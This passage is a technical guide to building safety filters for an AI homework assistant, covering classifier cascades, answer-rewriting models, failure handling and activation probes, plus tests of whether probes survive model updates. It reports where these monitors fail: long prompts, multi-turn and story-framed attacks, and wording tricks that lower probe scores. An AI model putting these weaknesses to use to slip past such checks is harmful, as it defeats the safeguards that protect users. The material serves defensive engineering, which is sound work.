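The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77% of the added compute, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A team that wants to save more should therefore start with this classifier, which reads all the traffic. Halving the compute it uses would reduce the total by 38%, while halving the share of traffic it passes on would save only 12%. Anthropic later replaced the small classifier with a probe on the generating model's activations, which uses almost no extra compute.

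The full system costs 5.4 times less to run than the original exchange classifier, but a team that adds a cascade to its existing filter will probably save less. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's switch to newer models and better software, which made the larger classifier alone three times cheaper. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat below the roughly 2.3 estimated above for a cascade compared with running the larger classifier on everything.

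A cascade can catch only what its first classifier passes on. If that classifier flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the larger one catches 90% of those, the system catches about 86%. Anthropic's cascade had almost the same vulnerability rate as the single exchange classifier, but the researchers had changed the questions and the payments to testers between the two tests. No attack from the paid programme got detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert testers outside the programme found attacks that did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

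Companies also differ in what their first classifier detects. Anthropic trains it to recognise attacks. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of an OpenAI system only determines whether a text is about biology. A topic filter like this is simple, but it sends all biology text, including students' homework, to the check that takes more compute.

### Rewriting the answer

Blocking leaves the user with nothing, so some systems replace a bad answer with a better one. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained a small language model to do this for other models. Aligner receives the user's question *x* and the original answer *y*ₒ, and learns to produce a corrected answer *y*꜀. Training minimises

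−log μ(*y*꜀ | *y*ₒ, *x*)

where μ is the probability that Aligner assigns to the corrected answer. The researchers collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them. Aligner first practised copying answers unchanged, then learned the corrections, so that it would leave good answers mostly alone. It needs only text, and a team can attach it to a model whose weights it cannot access.

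Ji and colleagues attached the same Aligner to 11 generating models without retraining it. With the 7-billion-parameter version, harmlessness on two sets of safety questions improved by 23.8% on average and helpfulness by 21.9%. (The 68.9% gain in helpfulness in the paper's abstract comes from two dialogue datasets that test empathy and reasoning.) The benefit varied widely between models:

- For Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, harmlessness improved by 47% on one set and 71% on the other.
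- For Anthropic's Claude 2, it improved by 30% and 42%, although none of the original answers in the training data came from Claude.
- For Llama2-70B-Chat, which already had extensive safety training, it improved by only 2% and 4%, and helpfulness on the second set fell by 7%.

These results are good evidence that a text corrector can work on an unfamiliar model. They also show that a team can't assume the same benefit after switching models, and that a corrector can make a cautious model's answers worse. Aligner's principles are in its weights, so editing rule 2 would not change its corrections.

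Aligner writes a full answer, which takes longer than giving a verdict, and it can't start until the generating model has finished. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The generating model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generating model continues from the corrected text. Aligner takes ten times as long as Stream Aligner to show its first token. However, Stream Aligner requires an interface that lets the generating model continue from edited text.

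The safety results for this successor are uneven. Lou and colleagues compared corrected answers with the originals and report a net win rate, the percentage of comparisons the corrected answers won minus the percentage they lost. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector applied to Llama2-70B-Chat, the net win rate for harmlessness was −12% after six rounds of correction and 36% after seven. The researchers attribute such swings to unstable evaluation, which makes both figures hard to rely on.

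Another approach has the generating model try again. *CARE* (2025) keeps the latest tokens in a buffer, deletes them when the enforcement model flags the text, and regenerates them with a changed procedure. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with the streaming Qwen3Guard, a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. Two judge models rated the answers to a set of harmful prompts. The share rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with one judge and from 64.7% to 95.7% with the other. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens. Since some answers remained unsafe, a service also needs a fixed refusal for when the last attempt fails.

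A useful flag identifies what the rewriting model needs to fix. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that sends the reasons for a low score either to a dedicated safety-tuned model or back to the original model, which can then revise its answer. The verdict "violation: 1, rule: 2" from the homework company's filter could be used in the same way. *RAIL Guard* also covers AI agents that operate software tools. The system checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out and can return a blocked action with an explanation, so that the agent revises its plan. The rewritten text also needs to be checked, whichever model produces it.

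### When the connection fails

Sometimes the enforcement model gives no usable verdict. Its reply may break off during the reasoning, or it may refuse to discuss the text, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did with long policies. When this happens, a filter that *fails closed* blocks the text, and one that *fails open* lets it through. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for gpt-oss-safeguard fails closed and marks the result as a parse failure, so the team can count unreadable verdicts separately from violations. If 0.5% of verdicts are unreadable on a service with a million answers a day, failing closed blocks 5,000 answers a day for reasons unrelated to the policy. Failing open gives attackers a reason to look for text that makes the enforcement model's reply unreadable. Retrying once, or asking another enforcement model, reduces both problems but adds some delay.

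A wrong message format is harder to notice because the model may still return a well-formed verdict. If a developer swaps the system and user messages in OpenAI's format for gpt-oss-safeguard, the model may treat the policy as the text under review. Leaving out a field can silently change the kind of check. The WildGuard wrapper, for example, checks only the prompt if it receives no answer. A team can catch such mistakes by regularly sending test exchanges through the complete connection, both harmless ones and known violations, including some that are harmful only in context.

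The enforcement model may also respond too late or not at all. With a prompt check, the service can hold back the answer until a deadline and then retry or refuse. With a streaming check, the user may already have read half an answer when the verdicts stop, so failing closed means cutting it off. In a cascade, the software can treat a timeout in the first classifier as suspicious and send the exchange to the second, if the second can handle the extra traffic.

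If the enforcement model goes down, a filter that fails closed blocks every answer, which makes the assistant unusable. That may be the right choice for a policy on weapons. For rules where a missed violation does little harm, a team might let answers through during an outage, record them, and check them once the enforcement model is running again.

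## Building a check on the model's internal representations

The first filter in the latest version of Anthropic's cascade is a probe. It scores activations that the generating model already computes, so no second model has to read all the traffic. The homework company could build a probe if it runs the assistant on its own servers, or if its provider exposes the activations. The company would have to label exchanges, choose layers, save their activations, fit the probe to them, and use harmless traffic to set a threshold.

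### Labelling exchanges

A probe doesn't take a written policy as input, so its training labels have to reflect the company's rules. The company can get these labels from its enforcement model. Cunningham and colleagues similarly labelled synthetic exchanges using a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They used its probabilities as labels, though yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Training on more than a quarter of their dataset did not improve the probe.

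If the company later allows piercing advice that covers hygiene, it has to relabel the affected exchanges and retrain the check. It can reuse the saved activations as long as the generating model and the chat format stay the same.

A small dataset can be enough for a basic probe. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts were enough for models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The paper's simplest method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as the probe's direction. It stopped improving at about 50 examples of each kind.

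The danger is that the two classes differ in some irrelevant way. All the harmful prompts in that training set ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of the harmless ones. A classifier that used only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99, so the author removed the marks before training. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write training examples, the first batch relied too heavily on telltale words. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first, then write prompts about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples that a few words gave away. Any team can run this kind of check before training a probe.

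The harmless examples should include some that resemble violations. For a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues included questions about past security incidents and requests to review code for weaknesses. The homework company's harmless examples would need to include answers that explain why home piercing is dangerous without giving the steps.

### Saving activations and choosing layers

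Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a hidden width of 5,376, so it computes 333,312 activation values per token. At two bytes per value, saving all of them for 10,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens takes about 6.7 terabytes in total. Saving only one layer takes 108 gigabytes. Averaging the values over each exchange before saving them would require much less storage, but the team could no longer train a probe on individual tokens.

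The team must extract activations the same way during training and in live use. *Harmful Intent* compares two extraction methods on four chat models. One takes the highest value of each activation coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other uses only the activations at the last token of the formatted prompt. Both detect harmful prompts well, but the directions they find are about 73° apart. For last-token probes, using the model's chat format instead of the raw prompt raised average recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 69% to 91%.

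A team can choose a single layer by training a probe on each layer and comparing the probes on a held-out validation set. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a linear classifier on the best layer is enough. Cunningham and colleagues instead join the activations from all layers into one long vector. They tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and every probe that used fewer layers did worse.

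*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Across nine models and seven safety benchmarks, the best single-layer probe had an average AUROC of 0.941, and the paper's multi-layer probe had 0.955. The AUROC gain was small, but recall at a 3% false-positive rate rose by 7.9 percentage points. A single layer can therefore look sufficient on AUROC and still miss many more harmful prompts in use. Extra layers don't always help, though. When Sim and Park combined layers using only the difference between class averages, AUROC fell to 0.911, below that of the best single layer.

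### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

For each token *t*, the all-layer probe computes a score and converts it to a probability:

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ)

Here *ψ*ₜ is the joined activation vector, *W* and *b* are the learned weights and constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. This is the linear probe described earlier, applied at every token. Running the probe during generation causes two problems, and Cunningham and colleagues change the training to deal with both.

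The first is that one odd token can stop a harmless answer. They therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which is on the harmless side of zero. Harmful content usually raises the scores of many neighbouring tokens, so the average rises too. In live use, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into a running value, so the software has to store only one number between tokens.

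The other problem is that each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers about ear piercing begin with the same harmless paragraph. One goes on to explain the risk of infection, and the other gives instructions. During training, the opening paragraph appears once labelled "harmless" and once labelled "harmful". Ordinary training counts every token equally, so it pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it breaks a rule.

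The *softmax-weighted loss* gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ))

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / τ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Both sums start once the window is full. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

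An exchange with only three scored positions, at −3, −3 and 2, shows the effect. The last position receives about 98.7% of the weight.

| Training loss | If the exchange is harmful | If the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All positions count equally | 2.07 | 0.74 |
| Softmax weights | 0.17 | 2.10 |

With equal weights, the harmful exchange has a high loss because the probe gave low scores to its harmless opening. The softmax weights remove most of that penalty. They also nearly triple the penalty for a high score in a harmless exchange, which suits a filter that stops an answer at the first flag. If every position in a harmful exchange scores low, the weights still add up to 1, so training raises the highest scores first.

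Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and that using both reduced it the most. With each filter set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe was more robust than the smaller text classifier from their cascade and nearly as robust as the larger one, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results come from a fixed collection of attacks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so nobody could adapt the attacks to the probe. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point, which they say may make the attack success rate look too low. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A homework assistant would receive many such requests, so the company would need to test how often the probe flags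 them.

### What a probe costs to run

A linear probe needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each activation value it reads. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion for a classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

The estimate for the probe uses the wrong dimensions. It assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096, but the released Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. (The 27-billion-parameter model of the previous generation, Gemma 2, does have 46 layers, with a width of 4,608.) The corrected figure is

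2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624

operations per token. The estimate for the classifier holds up. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the smaller model about 3.9 billion parameters without its image encoder, and two operations per parameter come to 7.8 billion. The classifier therefore takes about 12,000 times as much computation as the probe, instead of the 21,000 times that the original figures imply. Either way, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of generating an answer.

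A probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 11,000 operations per token, roughly 700,000 times fewer than the classifier. This is close to the millionfold reduction that McKenzie and colleagues report for their single-layer probes. These figures don't include the engineering work of extracting activations from the serving software.

Since linear probes are so cheap, a team can afford something more elaborate. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms that depend on combinations of activation values. With *z* now standing for the average activation over the prompt, the second-order version computes

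score = *w*₀ + *w*₁ · *z* + Σᵣ λᵣ (*u*ᵣ · *z*)²

where the first two terms are an ordinary linear probe and *w*₀, *w*₁, λᵣ and *u*ᵣ are learned. The researchers train the terms in order and freeze each one before adding the next. In use, the software stops after the linear part if the result is clear and computes further terms only for ambiguous prompts. On some models, this improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe for particular categories of harmful prompt. That is the best case, so a team should first check whether a linear probe falls short on its own categories.

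### Google's probes for Gemini

Long inputs are difficult for probes because the harmful part may be tiny. Kramár and colleagues studied this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained mostly on short prompts, then tested on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or among large collections of code.

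The table shows some of the designs they compared. An attention probe has several *heads*, each with its own learned way of weighting and scoring tokens, and adds up their results. The prompted version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, included for comparison, reads the text rather than internal representations.

| Filter | How it combines token scores | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
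|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | Learned weighted average | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | Highest-scoring token for each head | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
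| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Reads the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear mean probe fails on long attacks because a 200-token request makes up only 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt and barely changes the average. An attention probe can give important tokens more weight, but the small weights on hundreds of thousands of other tokens still add up.

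Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. Suppose any harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt would then contain such a token 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Rolling attention compromises by averaging over each window of ten tokens, so a single token has less influence, and then taking the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it.

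The probes' results also depend on their thresholds, whereas the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a verdict directly and has no threshold. The researchers chose each probe's threshold using short prompts, and counted a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The moving-average probe missed few attacks of any kind, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, so its low miss rates are weak evidence that it can tell attacks from harmless traffic.

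That probe resembles Anthropic's in live use, since both act on a moving average. But for its test, Google trained the probe on the average over the whole prompt and switched to a moving average only afterwards, while Anthropic's training already concentrates on the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues also did not test a probe that reads all layers. Their result is a reason to test Anthropic's design on long inputs, but it doesn't show that the design would fail on them.

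Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. Rolling attention did almost as well without any long training examples, with a weighted test error of 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts.

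Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one had an error of 2.53% and was not significantly better than rolling attention. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Replacing the linear mean probe with the best design reduced the typical test error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of 100 starting points usually reduced error by about 0.3 percentage points. A team should therefore compare designs before spending much time on repeated training runs.

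The improvement on long prompts did not extend to every kind of attack. Rolling attention missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, although the training data included such conversations. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story. Rolling attention missed 42% of these, about twice as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a list of existing jailbreaks, rolling attention did better, missing 2.4% compared with Flash's 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

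By January 2026, Google had deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment. Their experiments cover only prompts, so they don't show how well these designs would work on an answer the model is still writing.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

A probe can also detect more than rule violations. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect *high-stakes* interactions, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. These interactions include harmless requests for medical or investment advice, so a flag is a reason to look more closely, and blocking the request would often be wrong.

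The probes were trained on synthetic prompts from GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and records of AI systems using tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as fine-tuned or prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%, so neither would be reliable enough to use alone.

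Labelled examples from the service where the probe will run can improve it a great deal. Adding 32 examples from the target datasets improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on average AUROC. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, which might have improved them too. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. Its labels largely matched human checks, but the probes may still have learned the particular standard GPT-4o applied for what counts as high-stakes.

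Handwritten tests showed that a single word could change the probe's result. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language lowered the score, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". Putting a request for ways to harass people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary also lowered it. The homework company could write similar tests for its own rules, such as a request for piercing steps at the end of a long biology question.

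### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

*Harmful Intent* shows that AUROC can reveal little about how well a filter works in use. Its best method had an average AUROC of 0.982 across 12 models and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The simple difference between averages had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, the deployed classifier mentioned earlier, had an AUROC of 0.939 and 30.4% recall.

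As an extreme example, suppose 5% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the other 95% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.95, because a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one 95% of the time. But a threshold that only 1% of harmless prompts may exceed has to lie among the scores of that top 5%, above all the harmful prompts, so recall is zero. In practice, the highest-scoring harmless prompts are often those that only sound dangerous, and ShieldGemma did worst when tested on prompts of this kind.

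The probe's advantage over ShieldGemma doesn't mean probes are generally better than text classifiers. On the same test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught 99.6%. The main probe results also come from small models, and the prompts were single, cleanly written requests in English.

When harmful exchanges are rare, most flags are wrong even if a filter has good recall, as in the earlier example with 1,000 harmful prompts in a million. The table assumes that only 100 of one million exchanges are harmful. It uses the recall figures above for ShieldGemma and the best probe, and adds two hypothetical filters.

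| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 30.4% | 1% | 30 | 9,999 | 0.3% |
| Probe | 79.7% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Perfect recall | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Far fewer false positives | 79.7% | 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

If only 100 in a million exchanges are high-stakes, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate will be wrong in about 99% of its flags, even with perfect recall. At 43% recall, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct. Precision is much higher on balanced test sets. Half the items in McKenzie and colleagues' tests are high-stakes, so with the same recall and false-positive rate, about 98% of flags would be correct. Because precision is so low when high-stakes exchanges are rare, teams often use a probe to decide which exchanges need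 a second check.

To set the threshold, the homework company should run the probe on a large sample of harmless exchanges from its own service. If the filter can stop an answer at any token, the company should base the threshold on the highest averaged score in each exchange. If it instead allowed 1% of individual tokens to exceed the threshold, it could stop most long answers. The sample also needs enough long conversations, because the probe has more chances to make a mistake in them.

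Measuring a low false-positive rate requires a large sample of harmless exchanges. At a rate of 0.01%, 1,000 exchanges would usually contain no false positives, and 100,000 would contain about ten. After setting the threshold, the company should measure recall on violations that it used neither for training nor for choosing the layers. The threshold applies to this generating model, and updating the model can make it wrong.

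### Designs between a probe and a separate model

Some filters share part of the generating model but do more processing than a probe. A team can retrain a copy of the last few layers as a classifier, an approach Anthropic researchers have explored. The classifier takes activations from the generating model's earlier layers, so it only has to run its own later layers. If a team retrains 10 of 62 equally sized layers, the filter uses about 16% of the compute of a full pass through the model. A team can also train a guard as a LoRA adapter on the generating model's own weights. Both models can then use one copy of the main weights in memory, with the adapter switched on only for the safety check. CoPE-A-9B is an adapter on Gemma 2, so an assistant running on exactly the same Gemma 2 weights could share them with it. But an adapter that acts from the first layer changes all the later activations,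 so the guard has to process the text again in a separate pass. The guard can still take text and a written policy as input, as CoPE does. A team that replaces the generating model can't simply attach either kind of filter to the new one, because the retrained layers depend on the old model's activations and the adapter depends on its weights.

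## Testing whether an internal check survives a change of model

Suppose the homework company runs its assistant on Llama-3.1-8B and has a probe that catches most violations. It may want to move the assistant to another model, or just fine-tune or compress the current one. After any of these changes, the probe can stop working but still return plausible scores, so the company needs a test that detects the failure.

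### Why copied weights fail

An ordinary probe won't run on a model of a different width, but a change of depth is easier to overlook. If the company trained its probe on layer 25 of 32, the same relative depth in a 62-layer model is around layer 49, but Bakker and Louizos point out that the most useful depth varies with the model and the task. A probe that reads every layer, like Anthropic's, needs a model with the same width and number of layers.

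When width and depth do match, the remaining obstacle is orientation, and an example with only two coordinates shows its effect. In model A, harmful prompts have the activation (1, 0) and harmless prompts have (−1, 0). A probe with weights *w* = (1, 0) and no constant separates them:

harmful: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

harmless: 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1

Model B stores the same distinction turned by 90 degrees, so harmful prompts have the activation (0, 1) and harmless ones (0, −1). Model A's probe now computes:

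harmful: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

harmless: 1 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0

Both kinds of prompt get the same score. Model B still encodes the difference between them, because a probe with weights (0, 1) would separate them perfectly.

Smaller turns do less damage, but AUROC may not reveal it. After a turn by an angle θ, harmful prompts score cos θ and harmless ones −cos θ. At 60 degrees the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the order is still right and AUROC stays at 100%, but a threshold of 0.8 no longer catches anything. Beyond 90 degrees the order reverses. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative. If two models' directions were unrelated, a copied probe would therefore keep about 1/64 of the gap between the class averages, and the sign of that gap would be random.

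Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the only two of their six main models with matching dimensions. They trained linear probes on layer 25 of each model and applied them unchanged to the other.

One group of tests used multiple-choice trivia, and the probes had to predict which option the model would choose or which option was correct. Copied probes had an average AUROC of 48.0%, about what guessing would produce, while probes tested on the model they came from averaged 96.6% across the six models. The other group was closer to what a safety filter does. Each model answered prompts from two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and the probes had to predict those labels from the activations. Copied probes averaged 49.7% on these tests, also about the same as guessing.

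Individual results vary widely around the averages. On the trivia tests, AUROC ranges from 19.6% to 69.5%, and the highest result has a standard error of 17 points over three repeats. At 19.6%, the probe put most pairs of examples in the wrong order. A team that got 70% on one dataset might conclude that its probe had partly survived the move, so it should test several datasets before believing such a result. The failure comes from the coordinates, since probes that compare each activation with shared reference prompts work well between the same two models on most of these tests.

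### A direction that worked in a sibling model

Two models from one family may be more alike. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, describe a way to make a model refuse more harmful requests by editing its weights. From 50 harmful and 50 harmless instructions, they compute the same difference between average activations that serves as the simplest kind of probe, and use it as a "safety vector". They scale this vector to length 1, call it *ŝ*, and change every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

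*W*′ = *W* + α · *ŝ* · *w̄*ᵀ

Here *w̄* is the average of the matrix's rows and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input *x*, the edited matrix adds α(*w̄* · *x*)*ŝ*, a multiple of the safety vector, to its usual output. Because the method uses one vector at every layer, the vector can come from any model of the same width, whatever its depth. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues swapped their vectors. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts.

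| Model | Unedited | With its own vector | With the other model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The 32B model's vector worked better in the 14B model than the 14B model's own vector did. The 14B model's vector also helped in the 32B model, but less than the 32B model's own.

This is encouraging, but the experiment used the vector to change the models' behavior, and the company needs a filter. To change behavior, a vector only has to point roughly the right way. If the borrowed vector were 60 degrees off, its component in the right direction would still be half its length, and a larger α could make up for the rest. A filter also has to keep harmless prompts below a threshold. Abu Shairah and colleagues checked that the models kept their scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, but for the borrowed vectors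 they don't report how many harmless requests the models refused or compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length. The experiment suggests that the two Qwen models represent refusal in related directions, but it doesn't show that a probe from one would work in the other.

There is weaker evidence that families matter. A researcher about four weeks into the field informally studied six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. For each model, the researcher computed how similar the activations of every pair of texts were, then measured how well these similarities agreed between two models, a method that works for models of any width. On a scale where unrelated models score about 0 and identical ones score 1, the two Llama models averaged 0.61 over pairs of layers, while pairs of models from different families averaged between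 0.05 and 0.11.

The same study fitted a linear map between two models on general text and used it to transfer probes from one to the other. Between the two Llama models, a transferred topic classifier reached 97% accuracy, close to the 98.6% of one trained directly on the target model. Between Gemma and Qwen, the topic classifier reached 71% and a toxicity classifier 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Only one pair came from the same family, and those two models share a tokenizer, so the study supports little more than trying a model from the same family first.

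### The same model after an update

An update should be the easiest change to survive, because the new weights start from the old ones. Duan tested how far this holds for two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each, he trained linear probes on four tasks:

- *Harmfulness*: separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
- *High-stakes*: separate high-stakes from low-stakes versions of synthetic prompts on the same topics.
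- *Privacy*: detect personal information in a text.
- *Refusal*: separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

Each probe read the last token of the formatted prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five probes per layer on different subsamples of the data, froze them, and applied them to the updated models. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the main weights, and one QLoRA adapter, which is trained on top of a quantized model. The adapters were trained for general instruction following, refusal, or the removal of personal information.

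A *cell* is one combination of model, task, update, layer and training subsample. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 cells in the full design, because three of the quantized versions were not available for Gemma. He counts a fall in AUROC of at least 5 points as a large drop, and an AUROC below 70% after the update as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC (points) | Large drops | Failures |
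|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.2 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.6 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.6 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and Duan suggests that this also preserves most of its internal geometry. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. It harmed probes at most layers, so moving a probe to another layer is unlikely to help much. Merging the adapter into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change to the weights, and a team can't avoid it by serving the adapter separately.

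The large number of cells makes the evidence look broader than it is. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four adapters on each of two models, and the merged versions nearly duplicate the unmerged ones. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough that it probably holds elsewhere, but a different training recipe could change the 43% and 54% figures a lot.

The four tasks also fared very differently. These figures cover all twelve updates, including quantization.

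| Task | Median AUROC before update | Median change in AUROC (points) | Median change in recall at 1% false positives (points) | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 84.8% | −8.9 | −6.7 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 94.6% | −2.4 | −10.0 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 98.3% | −1.4 | −11.7 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 99.3% | −0.5 | −3.3 | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantization accounts for only 16 large drops in the whole benchmark, so at least 82% of the privacy cells must have had a large drop after fine-tuning. Duan suggests that privacy probes rely on narrow, surface-level features that fine-tuning displaces easily. Some of the adapters also retrained how the models handle personal information. A probe that starts at 85% also has less far to fall to 70% than one that starts higher, which partly explains the high failure rate.

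For high-stakes probes, the median loss in AUROC was 1.4 points, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 points. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means only one or two false positives. They also apply only if the threshold still gives a 1% false-positive rate after the update, so a team that keeps its old threshold may do worse.

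Refusal probes appear to hold up in this table, even though one of the adapters directly retrained refusal. Bakker and Louizos got a less reassuring result on the same task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to refuse. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC on the smaller model and 5 to 8 on the larger one, the same model Duan used. Quantization alone lowered the AUROC of the smaller model's probes by up to 3.6 points, mostly at one layer, and that of the larger model's by less than half a point. The company should therefore still run a test when its probe detects unsafe requests or when it has only compressed the model.

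A change of model may affect a filter on responses more than one on prompts. In a small check with 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's responses lost 8.2 points of AUROC, compared with 3.0 for probes on prompts.

### Drift, erasure and repair

When a probe fails after an update, the information it used may have moved or disappeared. In the two-dimensional example, an update that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (−1, 0) into (0, −1) causes *drift*. The two kinds of prompt are as far apart as before, but the old probe measures along the wrong direction. An update that moves both kinds to (0, 0) causes *erasure*, and no probe can separate them at that layer.

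To tell drift from lost information, a team can train a fresh probe on the updated model's activations. If the new probe works, the information is still there. Duan did this for 42 cells, and the fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so nearly all of the loss was due to drift.

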